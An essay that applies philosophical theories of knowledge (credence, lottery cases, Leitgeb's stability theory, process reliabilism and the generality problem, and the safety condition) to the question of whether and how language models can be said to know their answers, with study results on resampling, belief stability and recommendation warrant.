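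Hofweber and colleagues also point out that a model's probabilities are for the next token, not for the truth of a claim. They propose a way to get from one to the other. For any claim *p*, ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", and let as(*p*) be the total probability of all responses that agree and ds(*p*) the total for all that disagree. The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

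If a model agreed that the band was Oasis with probability 0.6, disagreed with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoided the question, the formula would give it a credence of 0.75. The same model might name Oasis in 30 or 90 percent of its responses to the open question. It might also agree when asked about The Stone Roses, so its credences in the two bands could add up to more than one. Hofweber and colleagues would call this a failure of rationality, but the result could also reflect a tendency to say yes.

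Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences, but warn that the techniques for measuring them may not track the truth. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best recent models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90 percent as well as all the remaining evidence together. A number that predicts decisions this well plays at least part of the role of a credence. But in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models became less confident when they received irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference.

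### The lottery problem

Even if a model has credences, a very high credence in a true answer may not be enough for knowledge. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, describe a fair lottery with ten million tickets. Someone who holds one ticket and knows the odds can be 99.99999 percent confident that it will lose. If it does lose, most people are still reluctant to say that the holder knew it would, as the philosopher John Hawthorne has emphasised.

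Raising the probability threshold does not solve this problem. For any threshold λ below 1, each ticket in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − λ) tickets has a chance of losing above λ. For a threshold of 0.99, that means more than 100 tickets, and for 0.9999, more than 10,000. If a ticket holder doesn't know in any of these lotteries that the ticket will lose, then no probability below 1 is enough by itself for knowledge.

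Knowledge also doesn't always go with the higher probability. Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper seems to know that their ticket lost, even if newspapers misprint results more often than a one-in-ten-million ticket wins. The newspaper's report depends on the draw, while the odds would have been the same whichever ticket won.

*The lottery paradox* states the principle behind a related paradox, that some probability between 0.5 and 1 is high enough to justify a belief. In a large enough lottery, a person would then be justified in believing, of each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false. One way out is to deny that a person may always combine justified beliefs. Another is to give up the principle, but requiring certainty instead would leave people with very few justified beliefs.

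A language model can be in the same position as the ticket holder. Suppose a tester picks a name at random from an old telephone directory and asks whether that person ever won a Nobel Prize. A model with no information about the person could say "no" in every resample with very high confidence. It would almost certainly be right, which would make its sampled accuracy 1. But it would be relying only on how rare Nobel Prizes are, as the ticket holder relies on the odds.

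Some philosophers reject the usual verdict and hold that you do know your ticket will lose. *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* defends this view, and Hill and Schechter say they are drawn to it. Everyday knowledge gives it some support. In an example from Baumann's *Lotteries and Contexts* (2004), "I will never be a multi-millionaire" entails "I will not win this lottery". If people cannot know the second, it is hard to see how they can know the first, and the same goes for many ordinary claims about the future. But anyone who accepts this view should probably also accept that the model knows the stranger never won a Nobel Prize.

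Baumann discusses another reply, from Stewart Cohen, that the standard for "know" varies with context. Talk of a lottery raises the standard by drawing attention to the chance of being wrong, which nobody is thinking about in ordinary conversation. This would explain why people sometimes say that someone knows a thing and at other times deny it. It would also mean that a researcher could correctly say that a model knows an answer, but no longer correctly say so after a colleague mentioned that it might have guessed. Baumann objects to Cohen's version and sketches an alternative.

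Jonathan Adler uses a lottery case to challenge the idea that a high ratio of true beliefs is enough for justification or knowledge. The case is relevant to sampled accuracy because the ticket holder's method also produces true beliefs at an extremely high rate.

### Beliefs that stay probable

In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) and later work, Hannes Leitgeb holds that a rational belief must have a high probability and that this probability must also be stable. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains that the probability must stay high when the believer assumes any other proposition that they do not disbelieve.

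A ten-ticket lottery shows how this works when the threshold is one half. Suppose someone believes that ticket 1 will lose but has no belief about ticket 2. It is then consistent with their beliefs that one of these two tickets will win. If they assume that one of them will, the probability that ticket 1 loses falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so the belief is unstable. They could avoid this by also believing that ticket 2 will lose, but the same problem would arise with each remaining ticket, until they believed that all ten will lose while knowing that one will win. In this lottery, the stable course is to have no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose.

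Leitgeb's theory blocks the lottery paradox without requiring certainty for every belief, but it may rule out too many beliefs. Douven and Rott report Rott's criticism that the theory is overly sceptical because it allows informative beliefs less often than a similar theory by Lin and Kelly does.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turned Leitgeb's all-or-nothing requirement into a score in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. If a model finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway may be more fragile than its belief that Paris is in France, even if it gives both the same probability. For a believed statement *P*, let *X* be the set of other statements that the model does not disbelieve, and let *t* be its belief threshold. The graded stability of *P* is

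γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of *P* given *x*. If this probability stays above *t* for 88 of 100 statements, the stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues obtain these probabilities from the model's internal representations, not by counting samples. Their main tool is a probe, a small program that uses the activity inside the model to classify statements as true, false or neither. They count a statement as a belief if the probe classifies it as true, and they set *t* to the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that subject. To estimate Pr(P | x), they give the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" and apply a probe to the resulting activity.

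Researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. A belief's probability alone explained a median of 46 percent of the variation in stability for cities, 39 percent for medicines and 47 percent for definitions. Much of a belief's stability therefore seems to depend on something other than its probability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, though this could be partly because the models were tested with the same statements and the same kind of probe.

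To see whether stability mattered in conversation, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and measured how much the probability of its first answer moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 comparisons, or 10 of the 12 models in each subject. The typical difference in movement was only one to three percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero in 24 comparisons. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain in most models.

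Probe scores can also be hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), who introduced this probe in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn that a score of 0.5 from an uncalibrated probe could reflect either the model's uncertainty or the probe's. Dies and colleagues calibrated their probe, but they describe its probabilities as estimates of the model's support for a statement, not as direct readings of the model's credences.

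A high stability score would not solve the lottery problem either. Suppose *X* contains only the nine statements that each of the other tickets will lose. Assuming any one of them lowers the probability that ticket 1 loses from 0.9 to about 0.89, so with a threshold of one half, the belief that ticket 1 loses has a stability of 1. Leitgeb's test excludes this belief because the test also includes "ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win", which lowers the probability to one half. In the graded version, one such failure lowers the score only a little. A stable belief can also be false, in which case a model that states it is sincere but wrong.

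### What researchers count as knowledge

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about what it takes to know this, from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

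| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that cannot be analysed into parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

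In 2024, 11 percent of the philosophers surveyed said that language models had knowledge, compared with 34 percent of the computer scientists. The shares who thought that models could have it in theory were higher, at 24 and 55 percent respectively. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are a rough guide to opinion at the time.

The survey's short wording of the true-belief definition left out the requirement that the belief fit with the model's other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues illustrate the full definition with Llama-3-8B. In its answers, platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but mammals do not lay eggs. They conclude that, by this definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. That seems harsh, since people say "mammals don't lay eggs" as a generalisation that allows exceptions. Still, the example shows how a model could give the right answer in every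 resample while having other beliefs that conflict with it.

Safety and sensitivity are not among the five definitions, so the survey does not show how many respondents would have preferred them. The list can mislead because it puts Robert Nozick's name beside justified true belief, although his own theory drops the justification condition and instead requires a belief to track the truth, which includes being sensitive.

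## Reliabilism and the choice of which process to measure

Under the usual analysis, a model that believes Oasis first played at the Boardwalk knows this only if its belief is justified. A language model often can't say where it learned a fact, let alone defend it. Process reliabilism does not require the model to do either, because it bases justification on how a belief was formed.

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) compared ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. From this comparison, he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the process's tendency to produce true beliefs. This also explains why justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away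 is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because brief and distant looks are more often wrong.

The process does not have to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman gives no exact minimum for reliability because the ordinary idea of justification is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that the minimum must be well above one half.

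### Sampled accuracy as a measure of reliability

For a type of process *T*, the simplest measure of reliability is

r(T) = true beliefs produced by T / all beliefs produced by T

Sampled accuracy has the same form. If each answer expresses a belief, and *T* is this model answering this prompt at this temperature, then the share of correct resamples estimates r(T), and the threshold τ is the minimum reliability for justification. The theory also gives a reason to exclude abstentions, as Calderon and colleagues do, because an abstention expresses no belief about the answer.

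This test would be hard to run on a person, who would remember the first answer when asked again, but a model starts fresh each time. The theory also suits a believer that has lost track of its sources. Goldman points out that people often forget their original evidence for a belief, and that the belief can stay justified even when they can no longer defend it.

Resampling tests only part of the history that matters to Goldman. He calls memory conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs if the beliefs that went into it were true. A remembered belief is therefore justified only if the original one was. Each resample repeats the step from the trained parameters to the answer but not the training, so even a perfect score would not show whether a claim came from a bad source, such as the music writer who confused two clubs. It is unclear how Goldman's requirement applies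 to a model, because its training texts are not its own earlier beliefs. Goldman also accepts that a justified true belief may not be knowledge in cases like Gettier's.

### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) attribute "instrumental knowledge" to language models. They define it by a set of abilities and distinguish it from the worldly knowledge that people have. In a January 2026 article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, Paul writes that a model has instrumental knowledge when generating the next word reliably yields true answers in a given context, but has reservations about whether current models are reliable enough.

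Of the three usual conditions for knowledge, belief is the hardest to apply to a language model. The truth condition is the same as for a person, and reliability can supply the justification, as it does for Goldman. For belief, a stable disposition to give the answer may be enough if the knowledge in question is defined by abilities, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that a belief must aim at truth.

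Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents when these systems are only models. If this objection is right, a language model could reliably give true answers and still know no more than tracks in the snow do, so a reliability score can't settle the dispute. Anyone who accepts instrumental knowledge still has to say how wide a "context" is, since a model that is reliable in a narrow context may be unreliable in a wider one.

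### One answer, many processes

Reliabilists face the same question about people, known as the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The events that produced this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. These types differ greatly in reliability, and reliabilists can't apply their theory to Smith until they say which one counts.

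The same thing happens with a model's answer. Suppose a tester asks for the birth year of a little-known botanist. The model reasons briefly, gives the right year in ten resamples out of ten, and would go on doing so however often the tester asked. On questions about the birth years of little-known botanists in general, it is right only 30 percent of the time. With invented figures for two broader types and a threshold of 80 percent, the verdict changes from row to row:

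| Type of process | Correct answers | Reliable enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering this question | 100% | Yes |
| Answering questions about such botanists' birth years | 30% | No |
| Answering factual questions of any kind | 70% | No |
| Answering factual questions after reasoning | 85% | Yes |

All four rows describe the same answer. A researcher who uses sampled accuracy has chosen the first row, usually without saying why.

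### Why the narrowest type is too generous

A device that prints "1879" in response to every question would be right every time someone asked it for Albert Einstein's birth year. If the relevant process is "answering this question", the device is perfectly reliable, and any belief formed in the same way would be justified. Its fault shows only when someone asks it about another person.

Conee and Feldman make a similar point with a case of bad reasoning. Jones has decided for no reason that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. As it happens, only elms have leaves with that number of notches. If the type of process includes only beliefs with exactly these causes, it always leads to true beliefs, and reliabilism implies that Jones is as well justified as an expert who knows what elms look like.

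With greedy decoding, the narrowest type makes reliability almost the same as truth. Apart from small variations in the hardware, the model gives the same answer every time, so its success rate on a question about a fixed fact is either 100 percent or zero. Every true answer would then be justified, even a lucky guess, and no false answer would be. Sampling at temperature 1 can produce rates between these extremes, but a model that consistently gives the same lucky answer still scores ten out of ten.

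A broad type has the opposite problem, because it puts good and bad answers in the same group. Suppose the tester asks for the birth years of 1,000 botanists, and the model gives the same answer each time a question is repeated. It learned 280 of the years in training. For the other 720 it gives a plausible year, which is right about once in 36 times, so it gets 20 right by luck. In total, it answers 300 questions correctly, or 30 percent.

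All 300 would score ten out of ten. Under the narrowest type, the 20 lucky answers therefore count as perfectly reliable, while under the type "such botanists' birth years" the 280 learned answers count as unreliable. A type that separated recall from guessing would give a reliability of 100 percent for the 280 learned answers and about 3 percent for the 720 guesses, but a tester who sees only the answers can't tell which botanists are in which group.

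### Proposed ways to choose the process

According to Conee and Feldman, a solution must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and base those verdicts on the reliability of the process. The last condition means a reliabilist can't simply define the relevant type as "belief based on adequate evidence". Without a general principle, they argue, a reliabilist resembles someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races but identifies the type only after seeing which horse won.

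Goldman suggested that the relevant processes may be content-neutral, meaning able to take inputs about any subject. This would exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts, a process that would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. It would also exclude answering one question about one botanist and, read strictly, answering questions about botanists in general, which leaves broad processes such as factual recall. The model would then be equally justified in its answers about the botanist and about the capital of France. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) describes a refinement by Kelly Becker, who chooses the narrowest content-neutral process that helped to cause the belief. Recall and guessing are both content-neutral, so this rule could separate the 280 learned answers from the 20 lucky ones if someone could find out which process caused each.

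Another approach relies on how people ordinarily describe the way beliefs are formed. Martin Jönsson showed participants clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. Beddor reports that more than half of the participants chose the same verb for 12 of the 16 clips. In a follow-up, ratings of how reliable the characters' methods were correlated closely with ratings of how justified their beliefs were. This is decent evidence that people classify belief-forming processes in similar ways, but it helps less with a language model. Viewers could watch the characters reach their conclusions, whereas someone who sees a model give the right birth year ten times sees only the answers, and would probably say that the model "remembered" the year even if it was one of the 20 lucky guesses.

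William Alston looked to psychology and proposed that only one type of process is psychologically real in each case. Conee and Feldman reply that a pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of boiling water at sea level, of boiling water and of boiling a liquid, and that all three are physically real. Similarly, a network that produces a botanist's birth year may be retrieving a birth year, a date and a fact about a named person at the same time.

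Jack Lyons has developed this approach furthest. According to Beddor, Lyons identifies the process with the complete algorithm behind the belief, plus the values of any psychological variables that systematically affect how it runs, such as how attention is distributed. For a language model, the variables might include the temperature and how often the botanist's name appeared in training. If recall and guessing use different algorithms, his account gives the right verdict on all 1,000 botanists. It is the most promising solution for language models, because researchers can look inside a network. But the classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained still often misidentified the process, and nobody has yet worked out the complete algorithm a large model uses to recall a birth year.

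James Beebe offers a statistical rule for choosing among types of algorithm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the rule is to start with the broadest type and divide it until further division makes no difference to the success rate. The 1,000 questions need dividing. If the model had an independent 30 percent chance of being right in each resample, it would score ten out of ten on about six questions in a million, but it did so on 300 of the 1,000. Dividing the answers into 280 recalled and 720 guessed satisfies Beebe's rule.

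However, the 720 guesses can be divided again, into 20 right ones and 700 wrong ones, and this division makes the greatest difference. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson raise this kind of objection, arguing that the rule either fails to pick out a single type or reduces reliability to truth. Avoiding the second result requires explaining why "recalled or guessed" is a legitimate division and "right or wrong" is not.

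Mark Heller argues that the speaker's context determines the relevant type. An editor who needs one botanist's birth year might then be right to call the process reliable, while an editor compiling a dictionary of botanists is right to call it unreliable. This fits how people choose models for a job, but it would make the model's knowledge depend on who is talking about it. Conee and Feldman also doubt that most conversations pick out a type at all. Speakers can also be wrong about the process. Jones may deny that Smith knows a bird's species because Smith barely saw it, when Smith recognised its song.

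Some reliabilists reply that other theories face the problem too. Juan Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief needs an account of what a belief is based on, and that this raises the same problem. In later work, Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 percent of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a reason to doubt that an evaluator must always identify one exact type of process.

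The comparison is fair, but Henry has better evidence than a tester who asks the same question ten times. Ten resamples are like ten shots from the same spot on the court. They show that Geraldine can score from there, but a player who had practised only that shot would do just as well. To get evidence of a more general ability, the tester has to ask different questions, and must again decide which questions test the same ability.

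### Believers who cannot tell that they are reliable

Even if we choose the right process, there is still an objection to the claim that reliability justifies belief. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always correct but who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman correctly believes, on a hunch, that the US president is in New York. BonJour argues that this belief is irrational. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so, and if he does not, he should realise that he has no way of knowing where the president is.

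Keith Lehrer imagines a man, Truetemp, who has had a device secretly implanted in his head during surgery. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. In Beddor's version, Truetemp suddenly thinks that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and believes it without checking a thermometer. The process is extremely reliable, but many philosophers deny that the belief is justified.

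A model that always gives the right birth year may be in a similar position. Its score of ten out of ten is evidence that the tester can rely on it, as one relies on a thermometer, but the score gives the model no evidence of whether its answers about botanists are accurate.

Internalists, who hold that justification depends only on states internal to the believer, can take these cases as support. Externalists, including reliabilists, hold that facts outside the believer's awareness can matter. They can reply that if a belief were justified only when the believer also had a belief about its reliability, animals and young children would have no justified beliefs, since they never think about where their beliefs come from. Goldman finds that unacceptable. He also asks why a second belief, about the reliability of the first, should make the first one justified.

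Externalists can also agree that Norman is unjustified and explain this by the evidence he ignores. Goldman's 1979 theory has a clause for such cases. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories from the age of seven are almost all mistaken. Jones goes on believing those memories, which are accurate. Goldman says Jones is not justified, because he could and should have used the evidence from his parents, and doing so would have led him to give up the beliefs.

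Goldman later applied the same idea to Norman, who should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed signs of it by now. Beddor tests this explanation with Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who forms a true belief that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to collect evidence about whether he is clairvoyant, and Beddor is inclined to think his belief is justified. This judgment supports the view that the adult's belief is unjustified at least partly because he ignored evidence.

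On this view, whether a model's answer is justified can depend on what its training data included about language models. A recent model has probably trained on many reports that language models invent dates for obscure people. If it could use those reports, and using them would lead it to withhold the botanist's birth year, its answer may be unjustified even though its recall is perfect. An older model, trained before anyone wrote such reports, would be more like Baby Norman. Two models could therefore have the same sampled accuracy but differ in justification.

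Beddor raises a problem for Goldman's clause with the example of a museum visitor who sees a red sculpture. A staff member tells the visitor that it is really white and lit by red lights, but the curator then explains that the colleague was thinking of another exhibit. The visitor is again justified in believing that the sculpture is red, but could still use the generally reliable process of believing the staff member, so the clause seems to imply that the belief remains unjustified. The same problem would arise for a model if a user warned it that its dates were unreliable and then withdrew the warning.

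Lyons instead blames the origin of the process. For him, a belief that does not come from inference is justified only if it results from a cognitive system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's implant did not develop this way, and BonJour's story suggests Norman's power did not either. A model's recall does come from learning, within limits set by the network's design, so it might qualify. A fact that a researcher edited directly into the parameters would be more like Truetemp's implant. Beddor doubts that origins matter this much, and imagines an alien who gains her species' normal clairvoyance through an accident with radioactive waste. Beddor thinks the alien's beliefs are as well justified as those of the rest of her species.

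Comesaña would also require a justified belief to be based on evidence, and Norman's hunch is not. A birth year that a model produces without reasoning might fail this requirement for the same reason. Written reasoning could help, but only if the answer actually depends on it.

A model would also find it hard to gain the missing insight by sampling itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. A model that treated each of its own answers as confirmation of the others would make much the same mistake. Agreement between resamples can be a sign of truth, as the SimpleQA results suggest, but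 the researchers could establish that only because they had reference answers to check the model's answers against.

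## Safety, or whether the model could easily have answered wrongly

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. Looking at a clock is usually a reliable way to tell the time, and this person's belief is true, but they do not know the time. If they had looked a few minutes earlier or later, their belief would have been false.

Under the safety condition, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. When a model names Oasis as the band that first played at the Boardwalk, the answer is safe only if the model could not easily have given a wrong one.

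### How much error each version allows

Philosophers usually explain "easily" with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is nearby if little would have to change to make it the actual one. The condition's three best-known defenders worded it differently:

- Ernest Sosa (1999): the person would not easily believe the proposition without its being true.
- Timothy Williamson (2000): someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
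- Duncan Pritchard (2005): in nearly all, if not all, nearby worlds where the person forms the belief in the same way, the belief is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* interprets Sosa and Williamson as allowing no false belief in any close world, and Pritchard as allowing a few. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, suggests that Sosa's wording could be weaker, because "not easily" might require truth only in a large enough share of the closest worlds. In 2007 Pritchard made his version more exact by requiring the belief to be true in all the very close worlds and in most of the other nearby ones.

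Pritchard's reason comes from an account of luck. A man whom a sniper misses by inches is luckier than one missed by several feet, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit him. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, applies this to the lottery problem. A ticket holder who believes from the odds alone that the ticket lost would be wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a careful newspaper would be wrong only if a typist had made a mistake and several editors had missed it. The ticket holder is less likely to be wrong, but less would have to change to make the belief false, so it is unsafe and the newspaper reader's is safe.

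This is a problem for any model that samples its tokens at random. Softmax gives every token some probability, so even if the model names Oasis 999,999 times in a million, a different random number would have been enough to produce another band. This seems very similar to a lottery result changing because a few balls fell differently. If so, the answer is unsafe however small the chance of error, and a tester could make it safe without teaching the model anything, just by switching to greedy decoding.

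Williamson also denies that safety is just a low probability of error. If you are safe from being shot by each person who might shoot you, you are safe from being shot. But many small risks can add up to a large one. A model with an independent 1 percent chance of error on each of 100 questions will get at least one wrong 63 percent of the time.

But people seem to know some things despite a small risk of error. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experienced police officer knows that a new partner won't disarm a mugger by firing a bullet down the barrel of the mugger's gun, even though that is more likely than winning the lottery. The encyclopedia concludes that defenders of safety still need to explain how close a possibility is relates to how probable it is. Without that explanation, a tester has to choose an acceptable error rate and justify it.

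### Truths that make the simple condition trivial

Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the toss selects the first. Your belief is a truth of arithmetic, so it could not have been false. If safety concerns only that one belief, yours is safe. But you don't know that 42 × 17 = 714, because the toss could just as easily have led you to believe the false equation.

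The same problem arises in tests of language models, even with ordinary facts. A tester can change the prompt or the random draws but not the history of Oasis, so "Oasis" is right every time the model says it. A model that named Oasis once and nine other bands in the remaining resamples would therefore pass the simple condition, because it would never have falsely believed that the band was Oasis.

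Williamson and Pritchard avoid this result by also counting other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. The coin-tosser's belief is then unsafe because the toss could easily have produced belief in the false sum, and the model's answer is unsafe because it could easily have named one of the nine other bands. A wrong answer to the Boardwalk question counts against a right one only under this extended version of safety.

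The extension brings back the generality problem of deciding which answers come from the same method. A broad choice can rule out too much. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, defends a broad version but mentions a worry about cases where you see a real cup on a table and someone might easily have left a fake spoon there. If a false belief about the spoon counts, you don't know that there is a cup. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version still fails to deal with necessary truths.

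### Counting wrong answers instead of right ones

A belief can be safe even if the person does not form it in every nearby world. Someone who sees a car coming might easily have looked at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but they still know the car is coming when they do see it. By the same reasoning, an abstention does not make a model's other answers unsafe.

A test of safety therefore needs an error rate that leaves abstentions out. For *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers,

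error rate = i / (c + i)

The sampled accuracy in the table counts abstentions in the total.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstentions | Sampled accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 0% |
| Bold model | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Boardwalk model | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 22% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the bold model counts as knowing the answer and the cautious one does not. Requiring safety can reverse this result. The bold model gave a wrong answer when only the random draws differed, so its nine right answers may be unsafe. The cautious model made no errors, so its four answers could still count as knowledge.

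The error rate is one minus the grade that Calderon and colleagues use. They require only a majority of answers to be right, whereas safety requires that few or none be wrong.

Four right answers are weak evidence that errors are rare. They are consistent with an error rate as high as 53 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound), and supporting a rate below 1 percent would take 299 answers without a mistake. A model that usually abstains must be resampled many more times to produce that many answers. A model that always abstains never errs, but it doesn't gain knowledge that way, because it has expressed no belief that could be safe.

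### Which cases are nearby

To test for safety, a researcher first decides what counts as the same method and which other situations could easily have arisen. The researcher then puts the model in those situations and counts its wrong answers, ignoring abstentions. The candidate situations below start with the smallest change.

| What changes | Boardwalk example | Reason to count it as nearby | Reason for doubt |
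|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) | The same prompt again | Only chance separates the two answers | Greedy decoding removes most of this variation |
| Wording | "Who made their live debut at the Boardwalk?" | A user could easily have chosen these words | The new wording may lack a clue |
| Irrelevant context | The same question after a chat about another band | Real questions often come in the middle of a conversation | A long or misleading chat may change the task |
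| Neighbouring question | Which band made its debut at another Manchester club? | The model may use the same method for both | It may have learned only one of the facts |
| Retraining from another seed | A new network trained on the same texts | Chance helped to determine which network the developer got | The new network may count as a different believer |

Ordinary resampling covers only the first row. A model can pass on that row and fail on the second, as the paraphrase results for GPT-4.1 suggest. Some of those failures may have been abstentions, which would not count against safety.

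Adding irrelevant context seems easy to justify as a nearby case, because hardly anyone would say that a person knows a fact if a passing remark about something else would have led them to assert a falsehood. It is harder to decide which context is irrelevant. A chat about The Stone Roses is not evidence of who played at the Boardwalk, but a user who insists that the band was The Stone Roses is giving testimony, even if it is false.

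Philosophers have argued most about cases like the one in the fourth row. In a famous example, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, looks at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. The usual verdict is that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a façade and formed a false belief. Grundmann cites a 2016 experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann suggesting that most expert epistemologists do not share that verdict.

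If a model names Oasis for every Manchester club and a tester happens to ask about the Boardwalk, the model is in a similar position to Henry. But a wrong answer to a neighbouring question doesn't always count against knowledge. Suppose you see a pencil on a desk and walk slowly backwards until it is a blur. Your guesses from the far end of the room don't show that you didn't know about the pencil when you stood beside it. Williamson would say that seeing it from nearby and from far away are different bases for belief. Likewise, a model that invents the birth years of obscure botanists may still know the capital of France.

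What a retrained model would have answered may matter even though retraining changes the model's whole history, because nearby worlds can have different histories. Suppose you see red shoes in a showroom with red lighting. You don't know that they are red if the owner could easily have put out white ones that morning. However, someone who learns a result from a reliable newspaper seems to know it even if they nearly bought an unreliable one. What another network would have answered is irrelevant if the trained network is like the newspaper, but relevant if the method includes the training.

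More data cannot settle such disputes about whether a case is close enough to matter, because a test shows only what happens in that case. Williamson accepts that people decide this partly by asking whether they would call the belief knowledge. Bogardus objects that this makes Williamson's version of safety circular and immune to counterexamples. That version would also be of little use to a researcher who wanted to infer from test results whether the model knows.

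### Measuring how far a recommendation holds

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) presents a graded test based on a related idea. It draws on Sosa and Williamson, and on Keith DeRose's proposal that a person's epistemic position is stronger the more the situation could differ from the actual one with their belief still matching the truth. The test's questions ask for a choice between two options, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, and have no answer that a researcher could easily look up.

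For each question, they recorded the model's choice at temperature 0 and then looked for reversals in four tiers:

- **Tier 0:** ten repetitions of the same prompt at temperature 1.
- **Tier 1:** about four changes that should leave the decision the same, such as swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- **Tier 2:** eight narrower contexts, such as asking about HR managers instead of managers.
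- **Tier 3:** eight wider or related contexts, such as asking about employees in general.

A single reversal fails a tier. A recommendation that fails tier 0 or 1 gets the label "no warrant". One that first fails at tier 2 has conditional warrant, one that first fails at tier 3 has basic warrant, and one that passes everything has strong warrant. Seven models answered the same 100 questions:

| Model | No warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
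|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Stated confidence was a poor substitute for these tests. Two of the models gave their confidence as 100 percent on whether an artist should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both reversed their choice in tiers 0 and 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its confidence as only 45 percent on Spanish and Russian, but passed every tier.

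To check the labels against something outside the models, Vardi and Sedoc had about 21 people answer each question. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This correlation was statistically significant for six of the seven models (0.37 to 0.59). For six models, adding tier 1 to tier 0 explained significantly more of the variation in human agreement, which is evidence that rewording and reordering reveal something that resampling misses. Adding tier 3 made no significant difference, although few recommendations got far enough for it to matter.

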